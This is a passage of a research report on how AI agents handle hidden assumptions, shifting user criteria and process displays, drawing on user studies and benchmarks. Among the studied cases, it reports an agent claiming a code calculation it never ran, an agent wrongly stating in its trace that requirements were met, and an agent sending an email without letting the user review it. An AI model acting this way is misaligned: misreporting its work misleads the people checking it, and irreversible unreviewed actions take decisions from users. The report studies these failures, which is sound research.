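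Disclosing an assumption is most useful when the user can easily change it. Several participants wanted to change an assumption and have the agent act on the change. Without that option, a user who learns that the agent used visitor prices has to start again or redo the sum by hand.

For small calculations, the agent can avoid the problem by working out more than one answer. For example, it can say that the passes save visitors $130 and Washington residents $54. This takes little extra work and spares the user a question, but the list of answers quickly becomes unwieldy. Two possibilities for residency and three ways of treating the daily prices already make six, and every further choice between two options doubles the number.

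Disclosing an assumption comes too late once the agent has acted on it. If the agent has bought non-refundable tickets for Saturday, saying that it assumed the family was free at the weekend doesn't help much. Asking before the purchase would take a minute and could save the family the price of the tickets.

The best remedy therefore depends on the kind of assumption. The agent can state an assumed budget or preferred source in its plan. For residency, it should ask the user or give two answers side by side. The user can't supply the missing price for the child, so neither a plan nor a question would help. The agent should keep looking for that price, or report the total with the gap marked and the estimate labelled as an estimate.

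### What developers tell their models to do

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to what people intend.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version of the spec with the previous one. By this account, a model that faces an ambiguous request should cover the different possibilities if it can, which in the aquarium case would mean giving both savings. It should check with people who might not stand by their request on reflection, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative.

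In a passage of the document that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." The model may predict what the user would choose, but it should not treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made." This comes close to ruling out undisclosed assumptions on anything important. But the passage is mainly about helping people reflect, and its example is an angry email that the sender might regret, so an agent can't use it to judge how much a tick box matters.

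Another part of the new version could make some assumptions harder to see. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as telling the model to work such information in silently or naturally where possible. An agent that remembers that its user lives in Tacoma can apply resident prices without asking, and will usually be right. But if the family moved to Oregon last spring, the prices will be wrong, and the user won't know that the agent relied on an old conversation. An agent needn't mention a remembered preference that affects the tone of a reply, but it should disclose a remembered fact that changes a figure.

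The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec already included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the weakest class of rules. Guidelines are defaults that a model can set aside when the context suggests it.

Anthropic's approach gives even more weight to judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that the company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules and decision procedures, so that its model, Claude, can find the best action in situations the rules would fail to anticipate. A formula for when to ask the user is a decision procedure, so under this approach it could inform Claude's choice but would not normally dictate it. In its summary of the document, Anthropic writes that Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding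 what is good for them." This is a reason to leave real choices to the user, but it doesn't settle whether a particular choice is worth interrupting them for.

Published guidance describes what developers are aiming for, and models can fall short of it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German technology article, quotes OpenAI's warning that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec." OpenAI has also published tests of how well its models follow an earlier version of the Spec, in which the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. These tests covered text conversations and left work as an agent for later, so they don't show how often an agent tells the user that it has filled a gap.

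### Assumptions that the agent doesn't recognise

All these remedies are open to the objection that an agent can ask about or list only the assumptions it recognises. An agent that never considers residency acts as if the chance of a wrong guess were zero. The rule for asking multiplies that chance by the harm a wrong guess would do, so the result is zero and the agent never asks, however great the harm. The trace may not reveal the assumption either, because it records actions and leaving a box unticked isn't one.

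The favourable reactions to listed assumptions don't answer this objection, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the lists by hand for Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which people prepare what a finished system would produce automatically. A researcher who knows the task can see that residency matters and list it, but an agent that has overlooked residency is much less able to do so.

Conventional software could catch some of what the agent overlooks by recording every tick box, filter and menu that the agent left unchanged on the pages it took figures from. This would catch the aquarium's residency box even if no model flagged residency. It would miss the Children's Museum, where there was no box, and it would probably produce a long list of irrelevant settings that someone would have to sort through.

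The user can also run the task several times and compare the answers. If one run reports $130 and another $54, the user learns that the request left something open. But this works only when the runs disagree. Magentic-UI took the same path through the aquarium's site each time, so ten runs would probably have agreed, and all ten would have been wrong for a family from Seattle. Their agreement could even make the answer look more reliable than it was.

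In the third study, two participants saw a display with few or no assumptions and worried, rightly, that it was leaving something out. But their only task was to judge the agent's work. In ordinary use, someone in a hurry could easily take a short list to mean that the request had been clear. A list is still useful, since listed assumptions helped two participants find errors, but an empty list is weak evidence that the request left nothing open. The aquarium family could protect themselves by saying in the request that they live in Seattle, but they would think to do so only if they already knew that residents pay a different price.

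## What happens when the user's idea of a correct answer changes?

A user can want something different by the time they get a result, even if they stated every requirement they had and the result meets them all. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, several participants changed their request after seeing some or all of the agent's work, and the agent struggled to go back and adapt. Anyone checking such a result has to decide which version of the request to judge it by.

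### Four kinds of change

Every change reaches the agent as another message from the user, but the reasons for the change differ, and so does the best response.

In the simplest case, the user's criteria didn't change, but the request left one out. Three participants asked for a different format after seeing the output they had requested. Someone who keeps all their recipes in one layout would have wanted that layout from the start, and the agent could have found this out by asking before the run. The study doesn't report whether these three had such habits, so some of them may have decided they wanted a different format only when they opened the file.

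Other preferences form only when the person sees the options. Five participants added items to their food order after looking at the menu. Asking them beforehand wouldn't have helped much, because people rarely have a view on a particular item, such as garlic puffs, before they know the restaurant sells it.

An obstacle can also force users to change what they ask for. When the main restaurant's website had technical trouble, one participant had the agent build a table comparing several vendors. This person may still have preferred the original restaurant, so the agent should keep the first request in case the site starts working again.

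Finally, a user can lower the standard without changing the request. The participant who accepted five tuna recipes out of six knew that one was missing, and two others also accepted small inaccuracies.

Only some of these changes are criteria drift, in which seeing results changes a person's criteria. The menu additions are, but a preference left out of the request isn't, because the person's criteria didn't change. The recipe case is criteria drift if the participant came to see five recipes as a correct answer, but not if they thought the answer was incomplete and not worth fixing.

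### Why grading changes the criteria

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term criteria drift in a study of people who build products on language models. A company may run the same prompt on thousands of inputs, too many for anyone to read, so its developers write automatic checks for the outputs. Some checks are short programs, and others are instructions to a second language model. The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each one. The user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

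Nine practitioners tried the tool on a set of 100 tweets. For each tweet, a model had to pick out up to three well-known names, describe each in a sentence and leave out hashtags. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but worked out those criteria as they graded. Five of them wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behavior.

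The rule about hashtags seemed clear until the model wrote "Nike" for a tweet that contained "#Nike". One participant wanted the company left out altogether, and another wanted it kept without the symbol. Both had accepted the same rule, which fits either reading, and they had to decide what they meant only when they saw the output. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

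Two participants changed a rule about proper nouns in a more worrying way. They began by failing any output that included anything else, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. One of them also gave two outputs a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades, so the recorded grades didn't always match what the person thought.

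Participants had up to 40 minutes with the tool, and their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they would have, because the criteria depended on the outputs people saw, and new inputs or a new model would bring new outputs. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes students make. The study, with nine people and one small task, was too small to show how commonly criteria change. It also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made mistakes that current models seldom make. Better models will probably give people fewer new kinds of error to react to, but they won't stop people from discovering new options.

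Both participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria were glad they had, and another thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. That works well for tweets, which take seconds to read. But someone who sends an agent to plan a trip usually gets one result at the end of a long run, so they form their criteria when changing them would require the most rework.

### Rating the same idea twice

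People's judgments can also vary when nothing about the work has changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one written by a person. The human idea was the same both times, and participants didn't know it would be repeated.

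The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The uncertainty range includes zero, so the group as a whole may not have become more generous. But individual ratings moved a lot. The test-retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice. The researchers calculated that one person's score would have to change by more than 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed.

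Participants were fairly consistent in how much they valued qualities such as originality and feasibility. Someone who valued originality most in the first round generally still did in the second, even if they scored the same idea differently. This suggests that a system can rely on a user's stated priorities for longer than on their rating of a particular result.

The researchers also used the first round of ratings to tune how the AI system selected its ideas. The tuned system seemed to do better, but the improvement disappeared once they subtracted the change in the repeated idea's score. That correction depends on the uncertain 0.44 points, so it doesn't prove that the tuning achieved nothing, but it does show that a small gain in ratings can come from the raters. The study involved no agents, but anyone who compares people's ratings of an agent's results from one month to the next faces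 the same problem.

### What a change does to finished work

When a user changes their criteria, some of the agent's finished work may still be usable. Suppose a user asks for a well-rated hotel in Lisbon for under $150 a night. The agent filters a booking site by price and gets 40 hotels. It opens the pages of the 12 highest-rated ones and recommends five. Then the user changes the criteria.

| New request | What the agent can reuse | What it still has to do |
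|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet instead of a paragraph | Everything | Rewrite the answer |
| A limit of $120 | The list of 40 hotels | Remove the expensive ones and perhaps open a few more pages |
| Free breakfast | The list, and any notes about breakfast | Look up breakfast where the notes don't mention it |
| A limit of $180 | The hotels under $150 | Search for hotels between $150 and $180 |
| Travel a week later | Descriptions of the hotels | Check prices and free rooms again |

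The agent has to search for every hotel that the new request allows and that it hasn't already examined. Suppose the original limit was $150. If the user lowers it to $120, the agent doesn't need to search again, because every hotel under $120 was already on its list. If the user raises it to $180, the agent has to search for hotels between $150 and $180. It has no notes on these because the original price filter hid them.

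Whether the agent has examined a hotel depends on the question. The agent saw the prices of all 40 hotels, but it may have learned about breakfast only for the 12 whose pages it opened. If just one of those 12 serves a free breakfast, the agent can't conclude that the city has only one suitable hotel. It has to open the other 28 pages or tell the user that it didn't.

An outdated answer is also easier to spot when the user has made a request stricter than when they have loosened it. If the user lowers the limit to $120 and the agent still recommends a hotel for $140, the mistake is obvious. If the user instead raises the limit to $180, the same recommendation meets every requirement. But the user may have wanted somewhere nicer, and checking the requirements won't reveal whether the agent left out a much better hotel at $165.

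### What the system has to keep

To determine which row of the table applies, the system needs a record of which criteria were in force when it produced each result. It can store every criterion with the time it was added, changed or withdrawn. If the agent made its shortlist at 10:00 and the user raised the limit at 10:20, the software can then mark the shortlist as out of date without using a model.

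The record should also show where each criterion came from. For example, a user might ask for something "well-rated", and the agent might decide that this means at least 4.5 out of 5. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) proposes that an agent show its criteria before it starts. For each judgment in its report, the agent would then name the criterion it used and say whether the user or the agent chose it. The user could revise the criteria after reading the report and save them for similar tasks. The paper acknowledges that reviewing criteria takes time, especially when the choices are unfamiliar, and leaves the question of how much of this work people will accept to future studies.

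When a user withdraws a criterion, the agent also has to drop the conclusions it drew from it. Suppose a user looking for a hotel says they will have a car. The agent finds no parking in the old town and notes that the area is unsuitable. The user then decides to take the train. Deleting the parking requirement isn't enough, because the agent would still follow its note and exclude the old town, where the best hotels are. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateForge, a program that keeps a list of current requirements and, when it removes one, also removes the conclusions that rest on it. On tasks whose requirements changed during a conversation, StateForge raised a model's average score from 0.37 to 0.47 out of 1. The paper's test found no clear difference between StateForge and a recap of the conversation that used the same amount of computation,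 so the benefit may come from any up-to-date summary.

The system also has to record the site, filters and date of each search, the pages opened and the facts noted on each page. Without a record of the filters, neither the user nor the agent can tell that the list of 40 hotels left out any above $150.

Finally, the system needs points from which it can resume. Four participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to go back to a particular step, change something and let the agent continue from there. In the hotel example, a good point would be the results page with the price filter open. Going back can restore the page and notes, but it can't unsend an email or cancel a room booking. The record therefore has to mark actions like these, and the agent has to cancel any booking separately.

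Keeping earlier work seems to help. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents web tasks in which the user revises the goal during the run, and compared several ways of handling the revision, using one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When the agent received the new message and carried on, it met 65% of the requirements on average. When it carried on with all the messages combined into one up-to-date request, it met 72% and needed fewer steps. When the browser was reset, it met 59%, or 53% if the request was also rewritten. Every run was limited to 100 steps, which penalises starting again, so a user with plenty of time would lose less from a restart.

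### How benchmarks handle a changing goal

Most benchmarks use a single-answer key, which makes scoring easy but can't account for the changes described above. If the key requires a pizza in the cart, an agent that instead produces the comparison table the user now wants is scored as a failure.

Some benchmarks add a simulated user, usually a language model with instructions about what to want. *Collaborative Gym* (2024) gives this model information about each task that is hidden from the agent, such as personal preferences, and the agent has to learn it by communicating with the user. It also has a version for real people. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a language model rates the results from 1 to 5, so more than one answer can score well. Working with a user improved the results, whether the user was simulated or real, but 65% of the cases with real people involved a communication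 error.

Two other well-known tests, τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, simulate customer service. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight, and the score depends mainly on whether the company's records end up correct. In τ²-bench, the simulated customer can also act, for example by changing a phone setting. The customer's instructions may include a second choice in case company policy rules out the first. Switching to it resembles revising a goal, but whoever wrote the task chose both options in advance. These tests therefore mostly measure how well an agent finds out what the user already wanted and provides it.

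Several benchmarks from 2026 do change the goal. Their designers usually work backwards from a problem with a known answer. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) uses the original problem as the user's final goal and invents a conversation leading up to it. The user might reveal a detail late, replace an earlier detail or switch to a related task, such as from finding a restaurant to booking a table. Only the last answer counts, so it can be scored with the original answer key. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Each type of change happened twice in a conversation.

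| Type of problem | Everything stated at once | Details revealed late | Details replaced | Task switched | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| Web search | 65.0 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Software repair | 86.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |

Replacing a detail did little damage on its own. The model lost two to four points on three types of problem and gained four in software repair, or two problems out of 50. Switching tasks lowered scores more in mathematics and database queries. In web search, scores fell most when the user revealed details late, perhaps because the agent had already searched in the wrong direction. Users who leave out a preference they already have may therefore cause as much trouble as those who change their minds.

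Zhang, Cao and colleagues set a harder test called IntentFlux, in which the user replaces some requirements and withdraws others. They kept a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the score. Eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when they received the final request in one message, but only 18% to 26% in the hardest conversations. To check whether length was the problem, the researchers also ran equally long conversations in which nothing changed. The average score was 0.73 in those conversations, 0.78 with a single message and 0.47 when the requirements changed. This is good evidence that the changes themselves cause errors. But the conversations contain far more reversals than most people would make while booking a hotel, so the results don't predict failure rates in ordinary use.

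Reminding the model of the current request helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. When Tack and colleagues restated everything the user currently wanted at each turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries after a task switch rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single message. Zhang, Cao and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave the model a perfect list of final requirements. Older messages seem to interfere even when the model has the right list, so the dated criteria in the hotel example would help but wouldn't guarantee a correct update.

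These two benchmarks mainly use short problems. DynaRev is closer to the hotel example, with 181 tasks on real websites. A user might ask for daytime flights and then say that overnight flights are acceptable if they save more than $150. Agents take different numbers of steps to reach the same point in a task, so the revision arrives at a certain stage, such as when the agent sees the search results. An agent succeeds only if it meets every requirement. In October 2026, success rates ranged from 28% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 43% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 37%. The DeepSeek model also judged the runs, which may have raised its own score.

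The revisions explain only part of these low rates, as many of the tasks are difficult in themselves. On 30 tasks in which the user only added requirements, the researchers compared giving everything at the start with giving it in stages. Across all the models, results improved in 32% of cases, got worse in 28% and stayed the same in 40%. One failure was more specific to changing goals. An agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable but still chose the expensive one.

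Some of the other new benchmarks test a narrower part of the problem:

- Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents during 165 web tasks with additions, corrections and withdrawals. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks with an added requirement. No interruption made earlier progress invalid, so the benchmark leaves out cases like the $180 hotel limit.
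- *AppWorld-UL* (2026) includes tasks that the agent can't complete as requested. If a shop has run out of a size, for example, the agent should ask whether the user would prefer another size or a refund.
- *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) found that changing the goal lowered the success rate of every method it tested. Asking good questions about a fixed goal and keeping up with a moving one turned out to be separate skills.

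In all of these benchmarks, the changes are scripted in advance. The simulated user raises the price limit at the planned moment, whether the agent has found good or bad hotels. Its requests never change because garlic puffs turned up on a menu or because five recipes turned out to be enough. The benchmarks can therefore measure whether an agent follows a changed instruction, but not how the agent's own results change what people want, which is the effect that Shankar and colleagues observed.

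Wang and colleagues ranked agents by users' votes instead of a fixed answer key, and several agents that led on OSWorld, a standard benchmark with fixed answers, came out in a different order. People voted after watching the agents work, so their votes can reflect preferences they formed along the way or standards they lowered. A user who got what they wanted and one who gave up on getting it may both vote for the same agent.

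### Learning what one wants or settling for less

A user who revises their criteria may be learning what they want. The participants who argued over "#Nike" had no settled view until they saw an output and had to choose. People who add fries after reading the menu are using new information, and an agent that held them to the original order would leave out something they want. On this view, the later criteria are better, and a checker should use them.

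The user may also be loosening the standard to fit the result. Participants changed the rule from "all" to "most" proper nouns after seeing that the model often broke the stricter version. If people always adjusted their criteria this way, nearly every result would eventually pass. User satisfaction would then be a poor measure of an agent's quality, and people would rely too much on the agent while believing they had checked its work.

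Both readings can be true of the same person, since the five participants who added criteria in the study by Shankar and colleagues also reinterpreted old ones. The direction of a change helps to tell the readings apart. A new criterion that makes the existing output fail can't be an excuse for that output. A looser criterion is harder to interpret. Relaxing the rule that every entry must be a proper noun was sensible if the rule was stricter than the purpose required, as it may have been. Accepting five recipes can also be a fair decision if finding the sixth would take another twenty minutes. In that case, the user has decided that the correction isn't worth the time, but their idea of a complete list hasn't changed.

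An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could have two groups request the same recipes, then give one group a list of five and the other a list of all six. Both groups would then say how complete such a list must be to count as correct. If people's standards follow what they received, the group given five should be more lenient. The researchers could then show everyone all six recipes and ask again. If people had lowered their standards only because they didn't know what was available, those standards should rise again. Any remaining difference between the groups would suggest bending.

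Having people judge the same incomplete list from somebody else's agent would also help. Someone who rejects that list but accepted their own has probably made an exception for their own, perhaps to avoid more work. Asking people separately whether the list is complete and whether it is worth fixing would identify those who had simply decided to stop.

Researchers could also test whether a changed standard lasts. A preference that someone discovers while reading a menu should usually last until their next order, while an excuse for a particular result may fade once the result is out of sight. Such a study would need a repeated item like the one Zhang, Wang and Chen used, because people's ratings vary over a few weeks anyway. None of the studies described here has combined these tests, so we don't know what share of revisions reflects real learning.

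Dating each version of the criteria lets users examine their own changes. A user who sees that they replaced "all" with "most" just after a disappointing output can ask whether they would have accepted "most" before the agent started.

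## Does knowing how the agent worked help people judge its answer?

An answer can meet all of a user's criteria and still come from work the user would have rejected. An agent may report the correct price of a museum pass but take it from an old blog post. It may summarise a scientific paper accurately after reading only the abstract, or find the right document after opening the user's bank statements. Only the process shows which sources the agent used, which steps it skipped and whether it overstepped the user's limits.

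This is a good reason to show people how an agent worked, but the evidence is mixed on whether doing so helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Scoring the work as well as the answer

In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of agents for fields such as medicine, law and finance should score the process as well as the answer, because scoring only the answer doesn't reveal when an agent got there by a lucky shortcut. They wrote yes-or-no questions about the process for 20 research tasks, such as whether the agent had opened a source for a certain fact. A language model then read the full record of each run and answered the questions. The agent's score is the share of "yes" answers, and riskier steps can count for more.

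In one task, the agent had to find a certain Formula 1 race and add up the points scored by drivers older than 28. The researchers tried three OpenAI models, all now old. GPT-4.1 gave the right total, 46, but scored 84 out of 100 for its process because the checklist required it to run code for the sum and it didn't. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but gave the wrong answer, because it made a mistake about the drivers at the end of an otherwise careful search. o3-mini scored 25 because it settled on the wrong race and described a calculation in code that it had never run.

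A good process doesn't guarantee a right answer, so a process score can't replace an answer key. On 15 tasks from GAIA, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini followed the recommended steps far more often than o3-mini but got one fewer answer right. Fifteen tasks are too few to rank the models.

Someone also has to decide what the proper process is. Adding five small numbers without a calculator is a minor lapse when answering a sports question but could be a serious one when working out a drug dose. Gritta and colleagues leave experts in each field to decide how much each lapse matters, and those experts would also have to write the checklists. But parts of a checklist can stay useful after an answer key is out of date, because answers change while skills such as choosing a suitable source still matter. Most users have no checklist and instead look over the trace to form an impression of whether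 the agent worked sensibly.

### Regretting a task that succeeded

People can object to how an agent worked even when they like the result. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The agent had to find a tuition deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check whether an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

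The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students raised this as a concern, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One wrote that sending it unchecked might be risky, "but it did a good job with the information provided." The average score for wanting the agent to ask before acting was 4.65 for the email and 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts that the work was competent but regrets that the agent acted without their approval.

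A milder form appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file on the computer. By contrast, few students wanted the agent to ask first when it checked the assignment, the task with the highest stakes. They could still look at the chosen file before submitting it, but they couldn't take back an email once it had reached someone else. The researchers suggest that this difference matters more than the stakes, though the two tasks differ in other ways.

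The study doesn't fully separate regret from disappointment with the result. The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, at 3.70, while the others scored at least 4.30. The instructions also told students to have the agent draft and send an email, so the agent arguably did what they had authorised. One student admitted asking it to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a review. Students therefore wanted a final check before an irreversible step, even after giving permission. They all did the tasks in the same order, and they might have reacted more strongly if the email had gone to a real professor instead of a test account.

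Reading a trace afterwards is too late for that final check before the agent acts, and 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews.

### Three displays of a finished run

The most direct evidence on showing people the process comes from the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged finished runs of Magentic-UI. They imagined that they had made the request themselves and had come back to find it done. For each run, they answered whether the result was correct, with "yes," "no" and "insufficient information to confirm" as the choices. The researchers made three kinds of display by hand:

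- **Flowchart.** Boxes show the agent's main actions, and arrows show their order. This display puts the most emphasis on the process.
- **Summary with citations.** A short text gives the answer, the reasons for it and an outline of the process. Names and actions in the text link to screenshots.
- **List of requirements and assumptions.** A checklist shows which conditions the result meets, followed by the choices the agent made on open points. This display is the furthest removed from the order of the work.

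All three displays linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and participants could always open the full trace. The displays followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the researchers still ticked it.

Participants saw three runs with each display, two with a wrong answer and one with a right answer. The paper gives percentages, which fit the counts in this table.

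| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

People recognised right answers with every display. The displays differed mostly in how well people caught wrong answers, and with the flowchart they missed more than half of them. The list did best but took about two minutes longer. The extra time may partly explain this, since people who study a run for longer have more chances to notice a mistake. The times include thinking aloud and writing down reasons, so an ordinary check would probably be quicker.

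Participants also ranked the three displays and the original Magentic-UI trace by preference, with 1 as the best rank. The list averaged 2.08, the citations 2.17, the flowchart 2.75 and the trace 3.00. Preferences varied widely, with five people ranking the list first and two ranking it last. But when the researchers asked eight of the participants which would best help them check an answer, the trace came first because of its detail.

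Each display came with different questions, which is a serious flaw in the comparison. With the flowchart, people judged a set of family hikes in Yellowstone and a link to an old version of the dog genome, while with the list they judged which gyms lie near a park and which lie near a museum. Spotting a gym that doesn't belong may be easier than spotting the wrong genome file. The scoring also differed. The researchers counted "insufficient information" as a correct response for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each other display. The study therefore can't establish that the list itself caused the better result. The reasons people gave for their mistakes are more useful than this comparison.

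### Why a reasonable process misleads

Six of the twelve participants accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." Four people cited the presence of evidence, including one who accepted a wrong result because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of."

Some of the people interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how users look for errors in a model's reasoning, began by considering whether the plan made sense. A sound plan shows that the agent chose a suitable way to do the task, but not that it carried out each step correctly.

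Suppose two people want the cheapest of three hotels for three nights with breakfast. The agent plans to open each hotel's website, note the room price, add breakfast for two, multiply by three and compare the totals. This plan would be hard to improve, but Hotel C lists breakfast at $18 per person, and the agent adds only $18 for both people.

| Hotel | Room per night | Breakfast for two | Correct total | Agent's total |
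|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 | $24 | $492 | $492 |
| B | $150 | Included | $450 | $450 |
| C | $120 | $36 | $468 | $414 |

The agent recommends Hotel C, although Hotel B is $18 cheaper. A flowchart would label this step "add breakfast," which is what the agent should have done. A list of requirements would probably have a tick beside "price includes breakfast." A citation could link to the line on Hotel C's website, where the user might notice the words "per person." To catch the error, the user has to compare the breakfast price with its source, and a general review of the plan won't prompt them to do so.

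Long tasks give an agent many chances to make such a slip. Even with a perfect plan, an agent that carries out each step correctly 98% of the time will get at least one step wrong in about 18% of ten-step runs, assuming the steps don't affect one another.

A reasonable plan is also weak evidence that an answer is right when nearly every run has one. In an invented example, 100 runs produce right answers and 100 produce wrong ones, and the plan looks reasonable in 90 of the first group and 80 of the second. A user who accepts every answer with a reasonable plan will accept 170 answers, of which 90 (53%) are right, compared with 50% of all the answers. As models get better at writing plans, the plans behind right and wrong answers will probably become harder to tell apart. In their planning study, He and colleagues suspected that plausible plans had misled people.

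Seeing the agent's process was still useful when its plan was missing a step. Six participants used the process to find errors or missing information. In the Yellowstone task, the user wanted hikes recommended by people with children, and one participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A flowchart can reveal a missing step like this to someone who knows what the task requires, but it is much less helpful when the agent did the step badly.

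Removing the process caused other difficulties. One participant said that with the list "context is very torn apart," and another didn't know how to fit the list into a decision. People went back to the full trace eight times when using the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. The citations could also confuse people by presenting steps out of order. One participant said that an early error makes everything after it unreliable, which is hard to see when the order is reversed.

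These returns to the trace may have helped, because someone who can't follow the list has to look at the work itself, where the error is. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that being cut off from the process may make people think harder, although they didn't test this. They later built an interface that links the list to the trace.

### What earlier research found about explanations

Before agents became common, researchers knew that an explanation can make people trust an AI system too much. In most of the earlier experiments, the system recommended an answer to a small problem and the person made the final decision. Researchers hoped that an explanation would help people notice when the recommendation was wrong.

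Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explaining an AI's recommendations helps people judge them. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was about as accurate as a person, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words behind the recommendation didn't improve on this, with accuracy at 88%.

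The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the admission test, explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong. But on book reviews, people who saw explanations did better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people recognised the AI's mistakes more easily on book reviews, so they learned to rely on it less.

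*Show me the evidence* distinguishes between reducing overreliance by helping people understand the AI, for example through explanations, and reducing it by getting them to consider the evidence for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried the second approach with 199 people, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

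These obstacles, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation did, but they didn't eliminate it. People who like effortful thinking benefited more. The designs that reduced overreliance most also got the worst ratings, which makes the approach hard to sell in a product. It is also harder to use with agents, because users who have to make their own choice first could spend an hour on the search the agent was supposed to do. A quicker version would have users write down what they expect, such as a rough price or a source the agent ought to consult, before they open the result.

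*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises 2023 work by Vasconcelos and colleagues as showing that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone. In the hotel example, the flowchart and the link both explain the answer, but only the link makes the price of breakfast easier to check. With the flowchart, the user still has to find the right page, which can take several minutes. The link leads to the exact line, so the user can check the price at a glance.

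A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, a summary of the research, explanations made no significant difference across more than 300 measured effects. This is a good reason not to expect much from explanations in general. But an average near zero can include some explanations that help and others that do harm, so it doesn't show whether a particular display of an agent's work is useful.

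### Newer tests with language models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have repeated parts of this research with language models, which write much more fluent explanations than older systems. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people used a model's answers to general knowledge questions. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources and contradictions within a wrong explanation were both associated with less overreliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of this research, distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to check from cues that make it look more authoritative, which fits the account based on the effort of checking.

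The same review describes an experiment that tested three ways of discouraging overreliance. Each reduced it under some conditions, but they generally didn't improve people's ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Making people more suspicious of everything isn't enough, because they then reject good work too.

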